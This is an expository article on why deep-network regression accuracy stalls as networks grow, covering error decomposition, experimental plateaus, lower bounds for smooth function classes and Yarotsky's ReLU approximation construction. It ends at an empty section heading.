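# The curse of dimensionality in deep-network regression: why accuracy stalls as networks grow, and which theorems offer a way out

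## Regression, degrees of freedom and rates of convergence

Regression estimates an unknown function from a finite list of its inputs and outputs. An engineer might know the drag on a wing at a few thousand combinations of speed, angle and air density, and want a formula that gives the drag at every other combination. The formula contains adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes so that the formula fits the known values as closely as possible. For functions with two or three inputs, numerical analysts have methods whose error shrinks at a predictable rate as they add adjustable numbers. With twenty inputs, the same methods need more numbers than any computer can store. This is called the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of adjustable numbers, the amount of data or the computing time needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

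Deep neural networks are a different family of formulas. For certain classes of functions, mathematicians have proved that moderately sized networks can reach high accuracy even with many inputs. Trained networks often fall short of this accuracy, with an error that drops as the network grows and then levels off.

### The problem, and two measures of error

In the standard set-up, the unknown function f takes d input variables, each between 0 and 1, and returns one real number, so its inputs fill the d-dimensional cube. The data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a random point of the cube and yᵢ is f(xᵢ) plus random noise. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up as a running example. In scientific computing the noise is often zero, because the values come from a simulation or an exact formula. *Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark,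 2022), for example, fits formulas from a physics textbook. Rates are easier to study without noise, because nothing in the data then keeps the error away from zero.

Fitting a formula g means choosing its adjustable numbers to minimise the training loss, usually the average of (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the n samples. The number of adjustable numbers in g, its degrees of freedom, is N. The sample size is n. (Papers in the field use these letters in conflicting ways.)

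A small training loss does not guarantee a small error, because the error is measured over all inputs, not only the sampled ones. The mean-square error averages (g(x) − f(x))² over the inputs, and its square root is the L2 norm of the difference. The uniform error, or L-infinity norm, is the largest value of |g(x) − f(x)| in the cube. It is never smaller than the root-mean-square error, so a bound on it also bounds the root-mean-square error. A small root-mean-square error does not guarantee a small uniform error, especially in high dimension. Suppose g is exact except inside a small cube of side 0.1, where it is off by 1. With eight input variables, that small cube takes up a hundred-millionth of the volume, so the root-mean-square error is 0.0001 while the uniform error is 1.

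Gaps tend to be smaller in practice. Duvigneau (2026), in *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning*, solves differential equations in two variables with known exact solutions and compares the computed and exact solutions on a 512 by 512 grid. Over five runs of the largest network on the Poisson equation (a standard equation of heat flow and electrostatics), the root-mean-square error averages 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the maximum error averages 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times as large.

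### Networks and their size

Networks are built from neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a number (a weight), sums the products, adds another number (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the result. The most common choice in the theory is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. A feedforward network arranges neurons in layers. Each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs, and the final step is a weighted sum plus a bias with no activation.

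The width W is the number of neurons in the widest hidden layer, that is, any layer between the input and the final sum. The depth L, in the convention of Jiao and colleagues, counts the weighted-sum steps, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. Some authors count only the hidden layers, which shifts every depth by one. A shallow network has a single hidden layer and a deep network has more. If every hidden layer has W neurons, the weights and biases number

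N = (L − 2)W² + LW + dW + 1.

Duvigneau's test on the Poisson equation uses networks with two inputs. The smallest has one hidden layer of 8 neurons (N = 33), and the largest has five hidden layers of 64 neurons (N = 16,897). Doubling the width of a deep network roughly quadruples N because of the W² term, whereas doubling the depth roughly doubles N.

Comparing theorems with experiments requires care because they can count parameters differently. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, count only non-zero weights and biases, as many theorists do. An experimenter who trains an ordinary fully connected network counts all of them. A theorem about a sparse network with N non-zero weights may therefore describe a network contained in a much larger trained one.

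A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function. It divides the cube into regions with flat boundaries and is linear on each. It resembles one of the oldest approximation methods, which also divides the domain into pieces but fixes them in advance.

### The grid argument

Dividing each axis of the cube into equal intervals of length h produces h^(−d) cells. In each cell, we approximate f by a polynomial of degree m. The natural choice is the Taylor polynomial of f around some point in the cell, which Lee, Trask and colleagues (2021) use in a short proof in *Partition of unity networks*. It differs from f by at most a constant times the diameter of the cell to the power m + 1, where the constant depends on the size of the derivatives of f up to order m + 1. Halving h therefore divides the error bound by 2^(m+1). The argument requires f to have r = m + 1 bounded derivatives, and from here on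 "smoothness" means r.

The other half of the argument is the price. A polynomial of degree m in d variables has (m + d)!/(m! d!) coefficients, a fixed number once m and d are fixed. So N is a constant times h^(−d), and, turned round, h is a constant times N^(−1/d). Substituting this into the error bound gives

error ≤ C · N^(−(m+1)/d) = C · N^(−r/d).

Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give the same rate in the mean-square sense for two classical methods: polynomials that span the whole cube, and finite elements, the piecewise polynomials of engineering software. (Whether any method at all can do better on general smooth functions is a separate matter.)

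The exponent r/d causes the difficulty. When r = 2, which corresponds to piecewise linear approximation, reducing the error tenfold requires cells narrower by a factor of √10, about 3.2. The cells must be narrower along every axis, so their number grows by a factor of (√10)^d, or 10^(d/2).

| Inputs d | Exponent r/d for r = 2 | Growth in N for a tenfold smaller error, r = 2 | Same, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
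| 2 | 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10,000,000,000 | 100,000 |

These growth factors multiply a starting number that is already large. A grid with ten intervals per axis has 11^d corner points, and piecewise linear finite elements store one number at each. That is 121 numbers for two inputs, 214 million for eight, and about 6.7 × 10²⁰ for twenty. At eight bytes per number, the grid for twenty inputs would take up more than five billion terabytes.

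The right-hand column of the table suggests using higher-degree polynomials to exploit more smoothness, which helps up to a point. But recovering the exponent 1 at d = 20 requires f to have 20 bounded derivatives and the polynomials to have degree 19. By the formula above, each cell then needs about 69 billion coefficients. The curse of dimensionality now appears in the constant C, which the rate leaves out.

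### Reading a rate from a plot

If the error equals C · N^(−a), then log(error) = log C − a · log N. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the measurements fall on a straight line with slope −a, where a is the convergence rate. Two measurements, at sizes N₁ and N₂, are enough to estimate a as log(error₁/error₂) / log(N₂/N₁).

Duvigneau, for example, solved the Poisson equation with splines, which are piecewise polynomials that join smoothly at the cell borders. Splines of degree 4 have a root-mean-square error of 3.69 × 10⁻⁵ with 1,225 degrees of freedom and 2.23 × 10⁻⁶ with 4,489. The error falls by a factor of 16.5 while N grows by a factor of 3.66, so a = log 16.5 / log 3.66, or about 2.2. The grid argument gives (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 for the best available spline, but Duvigneau's solver does not find that spline. It makes the spline satisfy the equation at selected points, which for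 even degrees loses one power of h and lowers the expected exponent to 4/2 = 2. The measured exponent is slightly higher because each axis needs a few extra spline functions at its ends. These make up a smaller share of N on finer grids, so N does not quite quadruple when h halves. The error of networks on the same problem levels off near 10⁻⁴.

Slopes are easy to misread because authors report both mean-square and root-mean-square error, and the first has twice the slope of the second. For example, a piecewise linear method with slope −2/d in root-mean-square error has slope −4/d in mean-square error. The choice of horizontal axis matters more, because rates in N, in n and in training time are different claims, and one implies another only for some methods.

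The rates in N and n coincide for linear interpolation on simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts). The sample points are the corners of the simplices, so the method stores d + 1 numbers per sample and N = n(d + 1). When Michaud and colleagues measured its root-mean-square error on physics formulas, the slope matched the predicted −2/d. They had to leave out test points within a tenth of the domain's width of the boundary, where some simplices are very large and spoil the fit.

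N and n are not tied in this way for a network. Grohs and colleagues point out that N unknowns call for about N samples in the case of polynomials, so the two rates agree, but that this reasoning is wrong for the classes of functions that networks approximate well.

### The parts of the error

A trained network can miss its target for several unrelated reasons. For regression, Jiao and colleagues derive a bound of the form

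expected mean-square error ≤ approximation error + sampling error + optimisation error.

The approximation error is the smallest mean-square error that any network in the chosen class can achieve, even if f is known exactly. The sampling error arises because f is observed only at n points. In the bound, it is the expected value of the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between the average loss on the sample and the average loss on the whole population of inputs. The optimisation error is the difference between the training loss that the algorithm reaches and the lowest training loss that any network in the class could reach.

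When its cells are fixed in advance, the grid method has essentially no optimisation error, because the approximant depends linearly on its coefficients and the best fit can be found by solving a system of linear equations. A network depends non-linearly on its weights, and its training loss has many separate minima. Some of these minima give the same function, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes nothing in the output. But an algorithm that moves downhill step by step has no general guarantee of reaching a global minimum.

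Each kind of theorem controls one term and ignores the others. A typical approximation theorem has the form "for every N there exist weights such that the error is at most C · N^(−a)". Its proof constructs those weights from complete knowledge of f and doesn't show how to find them from samples. The classical sampling bounds apply to the network with the lowest possible training loss and assume that training has found it. Optimisation theorems often guarantee a low training loss, but the error between the sample points can still be large.

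One also cannot just add the results of the best theorem of each kind, because all the theorems must hold for the same class of networks. Enlarging the class reduces the approximation error but can increase the sampling term, which is a maximum over the class. An approximation theorem may also use a network whose weights are too large for a given sampling bound to cover. Jiao and colleagues do present guarantees that include all three terms, for a special architecture of parallel subnetworks and a specific training algorithm.

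Because the terms add up, the slope on a log-log plot reflects the approximation rate only while the approximation error is the largest term. Suppose the approximation error equals 1/N and the other terms contribute a constant 0.0001. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 reduces the total about fiftyfold, from 0.0101 to 0.0002, but the next hundredfold increase only halves it. The curve flattens even though the approximation theorem holds exactly, and the flat stretch alone is not enough to identify which of the other terms is responsible.

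One can occasionally tell whether optimisation limits a network's accuracy. With a single input, any piecewise linear function with k corners is a straight line plus a weighted sum of k ReLU neurons, so a shallow network can reproduce the simplex interpolant exactly. Yet Michaud and colleagues found that ReLU networks trained on the same data, with the same number of parameters, were less accurate than the interpolant. They attribute the entire shortfall to optimisation error, since a network at least as accurate as the interpolant exists.

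Computer arithmetic also limits accuracy. The usual 64-bit format stores 52 binary digits after the leading one, which gives a relative accuracy of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, the relative accuracy is around 10⁻⁷. For polynomials, Mao and Xu calculate that the number of bits per coefficient needs to grow only like the logarithm of N to preserve the rate N^(−r/d).

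Rounding can also make training stop too early, well before the error is close to the floor. Optimisers commonly stop when the loss changes by less than a set threshold from one step to the next. According to a calculation in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (2026), when the loss is between 1 and 100, 32-bit arithmetic gives it a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. This is at least as large as the default threshold of about 10⁻⁷, so the optimiser may stop while it is still making progress. In 64-bit arithmetic the rounding error falls to between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹³.

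Still, 32-bit arithmetic alone does not explain why errors stall at 10⁻⁴. Wang and Lai (2023), in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, fitted a smooth function of one variable to 300 noise-free samples, and ordinary training left an error of about that size. Adding a second network, trained on the first one's error, reduced the total error to the 32-bit limit. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) used a different optimiser on a harder problem, the Burgers equation of fluid dynamics, and reported a relative error of 4.75 × 10⁻⁷ after 9.8 seconds of training in 32-bit arithmetic.

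## How the stall shows up in experiments

By 2020, mathematicians had proved that ReLU networks can approximate many classes of functions with small error, but hardly anyone had checked systematically whether ordinary training finds such networks. Adcock and Dexter (2020) tested this in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*. Their trained networks rarely got beyond four correct digits, even on very smooth functions.

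### The 2020 set-up

Adcock and Dexter trained each network on n noise-free values of a known function at random points of a cube, with n rising to about 1,000 in most experiments. Samples this small are normal in scientific computing, where simulating a single value may take a lot of computation. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 20 neurons (written 1 × 20) to 20 hidden layers of 800 neurons each (20 × 800), with over 12 million weights and biases in the largest. For each setting, they ran 20 trials with fresh random points. All trials used the same random seed for the starting weights, so differences between trials mostly reflect which points were drawn.

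They trained the networks with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and that did best among the optimisers they tried. On one target function with a single input, all 20 Adam runs reached the required training loss within 14,000 passes through the data, while no run of plain stochastic gradient descent reached it in 50,000. Most experiments used 32-bit arithmetic and ended when the mean-square training loss reached 5 × 10⁻⁷, or after 50,000 passes. A smaller set used 64-bit arithmetic, a tolerance of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ and up to 200,000 passes. The reported error is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the function. In eight dimensions, they measured it on 1.86 million test points.

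The competing method was sparse polynomial fitting by compressed sensing. It writes the unknown function as a weighted sum of about 3,000 candidate polynomials, so there are more unknown coefficients than samples. It then finds coefficients that fit the samples to within a chosen tolerance while minimising the weighted sum of their absolute values, which favours solutions with most coefficients close to zero. If a few of the polynomials capture most of the function, the method recovers their coefficients from far fewer than 3,000 samples.

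The comparison is slightly biased towards the polynomials. Adcock and Dexter computed the fitting tolerance from the true coefficients, which a real user would not know, and ran the polynomial solver in 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

### Accuracy on each kind of target

With a single input, the deeper networks were competitive with the polynomials on log(sin(10x) + 2) + sin(x). When the function oscillated ten times faster, both methods became less accurate, and a 20 × 200 network caught up with the better polynomial fit at about 700 samples.

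The widest gap appeared on a function of eight variables,

f(x) = exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64).

This function is analytic (it equals a convergent power series near every point), and its polynomial coefficients shrink very quickly. The polynomials reached nearly eight correct digits, while no network got beyond three. The same paper proves, however, that a specially built network with a suitable training loss would match the polynomials' rate.

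Three digits of accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Each input lies between −1 and 1, so f only varies between 0.88 and 0.93, and a constant function already has a relative error of about 0.006. A network with an error of 0.001 reduces that by a factor of six.

The stopping rule may account for part of this gap. A mean-square loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.0007 on the samples, and a network that stops training at that loss will hardly be more accurate at other points. The 64-bit runs are a stricter test because their tolerance corresponds to an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Even in these runs, Adcock and Dexter found it "typically impossible" to get beyond four digits of accuracy. But they show 64-bit results for only a few target functions, which do not include this eight-variable one.

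The networks were more accurate than the polynomials on a less smooth function of eight variables. This function is the eighth root of a fraction whose numerator contains factors such as 1 + 256x₄², so it bends sharply near x₄ = 0 and its polynomial coefficients shrink slowly. The polynomials' error got no lower than about 0.02, while the best networks' error was about a fifth of that.

The last target was the indicator of a half-space, which equals 1 where the inputs sum to at least zero and 0 elsewhere. The polynomials did not converge with more than one input. The networks did better but reached at most two digits of accuracy in one, two and four dimensions.

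A tiny network can represent this jump well. With one input, ReLU(x/ε) − ReLU(x/ε − 1) climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval of length ε, and its root-mean-square error is below √ε. An error of 0.001 then requires ε = 10⁻⁶ and weights of a million. Adcock and Dexter observed that the trained weights never grew nearly large enough, and they suggest that small starting weights and a shrinking learning rate kept them small. This explanation is plausible because Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and with one step per pass through the data, the learning rates of a full 32-bit run add up to less than 7. A deep network could still create a steep slope by multiplying moderate weights across layers (ten factors of 4 already exceed a million), but training did not produce such a network.

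The samples also limit accuracy on this target. With one input and 1,000 random points, neighbouring points are on average a thousandth of the interval apart, and the data don't determine the jump's position more precisely than that. Misplacing the jump by half that distance gives a relative error of 0.03. Without knowing where the jump is, then, no method could do much better than two digits of accuracy. This makes the half-space result weaker evidence against training than the result on the analytic function.

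### What larger networks did

Increasing network size improved accuracy only up to a point. On the one-variable targets, going from 10 × 100 to 20 × 200 improved accuracy only slightly. On the analytic eight-variable function, deeper networks did better than shallower ones when narrow but worse when wide, and networks that were both wide and deep diverged. The best networks had between 1,000 and 100,000 parameters.

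The large networks failed even though training reached a low loss. Adcock and Dexter show a 20 × 200 network that met the loss tolerance on noise-free data but had a sharp spike near x = 0.2334, between sample points. A 20 × 800 network had spikes across the whole interval. Large weights are not an obvious explanation, since networks with and without spikes had weights of similar size.

Using 64-bit arithmetic did not solve the problem either. Several networks became more accurate on the one-variable target, but the network with 20 hidden layers became less accurate.

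### Simple targets with a known good network

On most targets nobody knows the smallest error that a given network could reach, so it is hard to blame training for a stall. Fokina and Oseledets (2019), in *Growing axons*, avoided this difficulty by fitting x² on the interval from 0 to 1, for which there is an explicit network. Its building block is a tent function g, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and which three ReLU neurons reproduce exactly. Applying g to its own output s times gives a zigzag gₛ with 2^(s−1) teeth, and

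x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4^m

with an error of at most 2^(−2m−2). Ten layers of three neurons each therefore have an error below 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

Fokina and Oseledets then trained the same architecture from random weights with stochastic gradient descent, and the error stayed around 0.1. When they added one neuron at a time and refitted the output weights by least squares after each addition, the error fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, so the architecture had not caused the stall.

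*DeePoly* (2025) reports the same problem with an even simpler target, y = x. The networks had one to three neurons per layer and used the activation function tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. A single neuron can fit this target to any accuracy, because w₁ tanh(w₂x) approaches x as w₂ shrinks towards zero and w₁ grows as 1/w₂. In 32-bit arithmetic, training with Adam left an error of 0.016. Training with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients, left 0.0003. Adding neurons or layers hardly helped, and 64-bit arithmetic improved accuracy by about one digit. As with the half-space, the accurate solutions have extreme weights, far from where training starts.

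### A plateau in numbers

A constant error term also distorts the measured convergence rate, well before the curve looks flat. Suppose that the approximation error is again 1/N, but the floor is higher, so that the total error is 1/N + 0.01. A floor of 0.01 is realistic: the ordinary networks that Lee and colleagues trained as a baseline stagnated near that value. The slope of the log-log plot at a given N is minus the share of the error that still depends on N, so the apparent convergence rate is

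a = (1/N) / (1/N + 0.01) = 100/(100 + N).

| N | Error | Apparent rate a |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |

The true approximation rate is 1 throughout, but no row of the table shows it. Someone who tests only N = 10 and N = 100 would measure a rate of log(0.11/0.02)/log(10), or 0.74, and might mistake this for a property of the function. Subtracting the floor before taking logarithms restores the slope of −1, but only if one knows the floor accurately. If one subtracts 0.009 instead of the true 0.01, the curve still flattens at large N.

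Duvigneau's networks with five hidden layers show this stall on the Poisson equation. As the parameter count N rises from 321 to 1,153, then to 4,353 and 16,897, the average error falls from 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. Between successive sizes, the error falls in proportion to N⁻⁰·⁸⁸, N⁻⁰·⁸⁰ and N⁻⁰·¹⁶.

### Finding the cause

Further runs can often show what causes a flat stretch. The basic procedure is to change one factor and hold the others fixed.

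| Change | If the error falls | If the error stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | The network was too small | Another term dominates, or the larger network trains less well |
| More samples | The samples were the limit | The network is too small, or training falls short |
| Longer training or another optimiser | Training was the limit | Size or samples are the limit, or every optimiser tried gets stuck |
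| 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic | Rounding was the limit, directly or by stopping training early | Rounding is not the main limit |

Recording the training loss alongside the test error helps identify the cause of a stall. If longer training keeps lowering the loss but not the test error, the network is fitting the sample points without improving between them, which suggests that the samples are the cause. The spiky 20 × 800 network is an extreme case. If the loss stops falling while still well above the rounding level, the cause is the network's size or its training, not the samples. Testing on a target with a known good network, such as x², can then distinguish between these two causes.

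Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues (2025), in *SUPN*, fitted polynomials to a function of ten variables using 100,000 sample points. Beyond about 1,000 coefficients, the fit suffered from sampling error, so they repeated it with ten million points to remove this error and show how accurate the polynomials could be. They also varied the ratio of samples to parameters for their networks with one input. With well-placed points, one sample per parameter was enough on a smooth target, and two were enough on targets with a kink or a jump.

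When Adcock and Dexter moved from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic, they also tightened the loss tolerance by nine orders of magnitude and allowed four times as many training passes. The gain in accuracy may therefore come from longer training as much as from higher precision. A cleaner test would first switch to 64-bit arithmetic with the old tolerance, then tighten the tolerance.

Changing the network's size is the test that isolates approximation error least well, because a larger network also changes the training problem and may need more samples. An error curve that stays flat as the network grows therefore does not prove that the approximation error is small.

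Two sample sizes may also be too few to show whether more data helps. On the half-space function in four dimensions, Adcock and Dexter observed double descent, in which the error falls, rises and falls again as the sample grows. Someone who measured the error only once on each side of the peak could conclude that more data makes no difference.

Sometimes no single change reduces the error much. If the samples and the training each contribute 0.005 to an error of 0.01, removing either contribution only halves the error. Reducing it by more than half requires improving both together.

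### Smooth activations and stronger optimisers, 2025–2026

In their 2020 experiments, Adcock and Dexter tested ReLU networks trained with Adam, and they expected other combinations of network and optimizer to do better. Since then, the error level at which accuracy stalls has fallen a lot for networks that solve differential equations. The evidence of improvement is more mixed for regression from samples.

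A smooth activation alone does not prevent the stall. Duvigneau used tanh and trained with 2,000 steps of Adam, then with BFGS, a relative of L-BFGS, until the loss stopped falling. The plateau near 10⁻⁴ on the Poisson equation appeared again on the Burgers and Navier–Stokes equations. On the Poisson equation, the remaining error was mostly at the domain's boundary. Duvigneau takes this as a sign that the loss wrongly balanced the equation against the boundary values, a problem that plain regression does not have.

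Changing the optimiser had a much larger effect. The Gauss–Newton method treats the network as a linear function of its weights near their current values, solves the resulting least-squares problem, and repeats. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* reports that a version of this method reached a relative error of 6 × 10⁻¹² on a Poisson equation in ten variables, where the best earlier result was about 10⁻⁵. The network had 17,241 parameters and trained for 54 minutes on one graphics processor. In five variables the error was 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. A moderately sized network can therefore represent a smooth function of ten variables to eleven digits, and training can find the weights that do so.

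We can infer little from these successes about learning from 1,000 samples. The solver checks the equation at 32,768 points inside the domain and thousands more on the boundary, and it could easily add more because it needs no simulation to supply the values. It also didn't reach high accuracy on every problem. On a Navier–Stokes problem, the error fell from 0.014 to 0.0001, which is still only about four digits of accuracy.

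The closest recent counterpart to the 2020 study for regression is by Morrow and colleagues, who trained more than 16,000 models on noise-free functions of one, two and ten variables. They trained the tanh networks with 5,000 passes of Adam, then up to 1,000 steps of a Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss. Many of the samples were far larger than in the 2020 study, with 100,000 points in ten dimensions. On smooth functions of one variable, polynomials still overtook every kind of network once they had enough coefficients. Ordinary tanh networks did best on a two-variable function that depends only on the distance from a point, a shape that products of one-variable polynomials approximate poorly.

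Morrow and colleagues designed the shallow universal polynomial network (SUPN), which places a polynomial q inside each tanh neuron. One such neuron can imitate the polynomial, since S · tanh(q(x)/S) approaches q(x) as S grows. They use this to prove that a SUPN can come as close as desired to the accuracy of the best polynomial with only one extra parameter. In ten dimensions, trained SUPNs were about ten times as accurate as ordinary tanh networks. But on the Runge function 1/(1 + (cx)²), a classic test with a narrow peak, polynomial error fell exponentially with the number of coefficients, while the error of trained SUPNs fell only as a fixed power of N. Even with a Newton method and plentiful noise-free samples, training did not find the networks that the theorem proves exist.

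Better optimisers seem to help in regression too. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) compares a Gauss–Newton method with Adam, L-BFGS and four other optimisers on tasks that include regression. The Gauss–Newton method's results were comparable to those of the other optimisers or, in most cases, better. It was often at least as fast as Adam, because it needed far fewer steps.

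## What is possible for general smooth functions

Better training can bring a network closer to the best accuracy its size allows, but some limits hold for every method. At the grid method's rate of N^(−r/d), with r = 2 and d = 20, one more correct digit requires ten billion times as many parameters. Whether a better method can avoid this growth depends on whether one counts parameters, bits or noisy samples. Separate theorems cover each case, and they rest on different assumptions.

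The theorems in this section all concern the worst function in a large class. Below, "the smooth class" means all functions on the d-dimensional cube whose values and derivatives up to order r lie between −1 and 1.

### Limits on parameters, bits and samples

Most proofs of these limits use the same test functions. They divide the cube into K^d cells of side h = 1/K and place in each cell a smooth bump that falls to zero at the cell's border. A bump of height a and width h has derivatives of order r of size about a/h^r, so it stays in the smooth class only if a is at most c · h^r for some constant c. Within this height bound, each bump can point up or down independently of the others.

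In 1989, Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that if a method describes each function by N numbers that depend continuously on the function, its worst error on the smooth class is at least a constant times N^(−r/d). Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, applies the theorem to networks and stresses that it assumes nothing about how the approximation depends on the N numbers. The theorem therefore covers polynomials, splines and networks.

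The bumps show why continuity matters. A function made of N + 1 bumps is determined by their heights. The functions whose heights all lie between −c · h^r and c · h^r, with at least one height equal to one of these limits, form the surface of a cube in N + 1 dimensions, which is a deformed sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology, every continuous map from such a surface to lists of N numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. So if the N parameters depend continuously on the function, some function f gets the same parameters as −f. The method returns one approximation for both, and its error is at least c · h^r for at least one of them. With N + 1 cells, h is about N^(−1/d), which gives a bound of order N^(−r/d).

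Continuity is a natural condition for a polynomial fit, because a small change in the function changes the coefficients only slightly. It is less natural for networks because, as Yarotsky points out, the best weights generally jump as the function varies, even with a single hidden layer.

A limit based on the number of bits holds without any such condition. A method that describes f in m bits has at most 2^m possible outputs, because each string of m bits decodes to a single function. Its worst error is therefore at least the smallest ε for which 2^m balls of radius ε cover the class. Mao and Xu prove that the best m-bit method attains exactly this value. The relation between m and ε is the metric entropy of the class. For functions with r derivatives bounded in the mean-square sense (a Sobolev class), Mikhail Birman and Mikhail Solomyak proved that the best root-mean-square error with m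 bits lies between two constant multiples of m^(−r/d).

The bumps prove the lower bound in this statement for the uniform error. Each of the K^d bumps can point up or down, which gives 2^(K^d) functions. With fewer than K^d bits, two of these functions must share the same bit string. They differ by 2c · h^r at the peak of some bump, so the function decoded from that string differs from at least one of them by at least c · h^r there.

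The bound on bits doesn't by itself limit the number of parameters, because a single real number can hold any number of bits.

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can guarantee an expected mean-square error below a constant times n^(−2r/(2r+d)) from n noisy samples. The grid method shows where this exponent comes from. A cell of side h contains about n · h^d samples, and averaging over them leaves a squared error of about 1/(n · h^d) from the noise. The polynomial in the cell adds a squared error of about h^(2r). Narrower cells reduce the polynomial's error but leave fewer samples to average out the noise. The two errors are equal at h = n^(−1/(2r+d)), where each is about n^(−2r/(2r+d)), matching the exponent in Stone's limit.

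To halve the mean-square error, one therefore has to multiply n by 2^((2r+d)/2r), which is 2^(1+d/4) when r = 2.

| Inputs d | Exponent in n, r = 2 | Data needed to halve the mean-square error | Data needed for a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 8 | 1/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 20 | 1/6 | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

Removing the noise helps, but the error still falls slowly when d is large. If we divide the cube into 2n cells, at least half of them contain no sample. Suppose f is zero except for a bump in each empty cell. Then f and −f are both zero at every sample point, so any method returns the same answer for both, and its root-mean-square error on one of them is at least a constant times n^(−r/d). At r = 2 and d = 20, halving the mean-square error still takes 32 times as much data.

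None of these limits explains a plateau, because they all allow the error to keep falling along a straight line on a log-log plot, though with a gentle slope. They don't even require a gentle slope for the eight-variable function that Adcock and Dexter's networks failed to approximate well, since that function has bounded derivatives of every order.

### Building a smooth function from ReLU neurons

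Yarotsky proved that deep ReLU networks can match the classical rate, even though they are piecewise linear and piecewise linear functions on a fixed grid gain nothing from smoothness beyond r = 2. He built polynomials out of ReLU neurons and then repeated the grid argument.

The starting point is the network for x² that Fokina and Oseledets tried to train, which subtracts the scaled sawtooth functions g₁/4, g₂/16 and so on from x. To see why this works, draw the parabola x² on the interval from 0 to 1 and connect 2^m + 1 equally spaced points on it with straight lines. Call the result fₘ. On an interval of length h, the straight line lies above the parabola by h²/4 at the midpoint, wherever the interval is. Adding all the midpoints as new corners therefore lowers the line by the same amount in every interval. The correction is a row of identical teeth, and

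fₘ₋₁(x) − fₘ(x) = gₘ(x)/4^m.

Since f₀(x) = x, adding up the corrections gives the formula. The error after m steps is h²/4 = 2^(−2m−2), where h = 2^(−m).

Each step in approximating the parabola uses a few neurons and divides the error by four, so ten steps bring the error below a millionth. Straight-line interpolation needs 500 pieces to reach an error of a millionth, and a shallow network needs one neuron for almost every piece.

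Depth is necessary for this efficiency. A network with k hidden layers and U neurons in total has at most (2U)^k linear pieces along any line. Yarotsky uses this bound to show that such a network needs at least a constant times ε^(−1/(2k)) neurons to approximate any nonlinear, twice continuously differentiable function to within error ε.

Squares then give products, through the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

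Three copies of the squaring network, with their inputs rescaled to between 0 and 1, multiply two numbers to accuracy ε using a number of neurons proportional to log(1/ε). Yarotsky arranges the copies so that the output is exactly zero whenever either number is zero. Chaining these multiplication networks multiplies three or more numbers.

The remaining step is to split the cube into pieces. A classical grid method can switch abruptly from one polynomial to the next at a cell border, but a ReLU network is continuous, so Yarotsky uses a partition of unity, a set of overlapping functions that add up to 1 at every point. Each point of a grid with spacing 1/K has its own function φ, which is a product of d trapezoids, one per coordinate. Each trapezoid equals 1 within 1/(3K) of the grid point's coordinate and falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 2/(3K).

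At each grid point, let P be the Taylor polynomial of f of degree r − 1. The sum of all the products φ · P approximates f with an error of at most a constant times K^(−r), as in the grid argument. Expanding the polynomials gives a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of at most d + r − 1 simple factors. A small multiplication network approximates each product, and the output layer multiplies it by its coefficient and adds the results. Each multiplication network outputs exactly zero when one of its factors is zero. At any point of the cube, at most 2^d of the functions φ are non-zero, so only their subnetworks contribute an error, however fine the grid is.

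There are about K^d subnetworks, each of size proportional to log(1/ε), and K is about ε^(−1/r). Hence

N ≤ C · ε^(−d/r) · (ln(1/ε) + 1),

with a depth proportional to ln(1/ε) + 1. Solved for the error, this is N^(−r/d) up to a power of ln N.

Deep ReLU networks thus match the classical rate up to logarithmic factors, but don't exceed it. This particular network implements a classical method with ReLU neurons. Only its output weights depend on f, and they do so linearly, so the theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli rules out a faster rate for it.

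The constant is large too. Yarotsky bounds the error of the blended polynomials by 2^d · d^r/(r! · K^r) and allows this error to be half of the total. For r = 2, d = 20 and a total error of 0.01, K is about 200,000 and the grid has more than 10¹⁰⁶ points. The factor 2^d can be dropped, because the functions φ are never negative and add up to 1, so the error of the blend cannot exceed the largest error of any single polynomial. Without that factor, K falls to 200, but the grid still has about 10⁴⁶ points.

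### Twice the exponent

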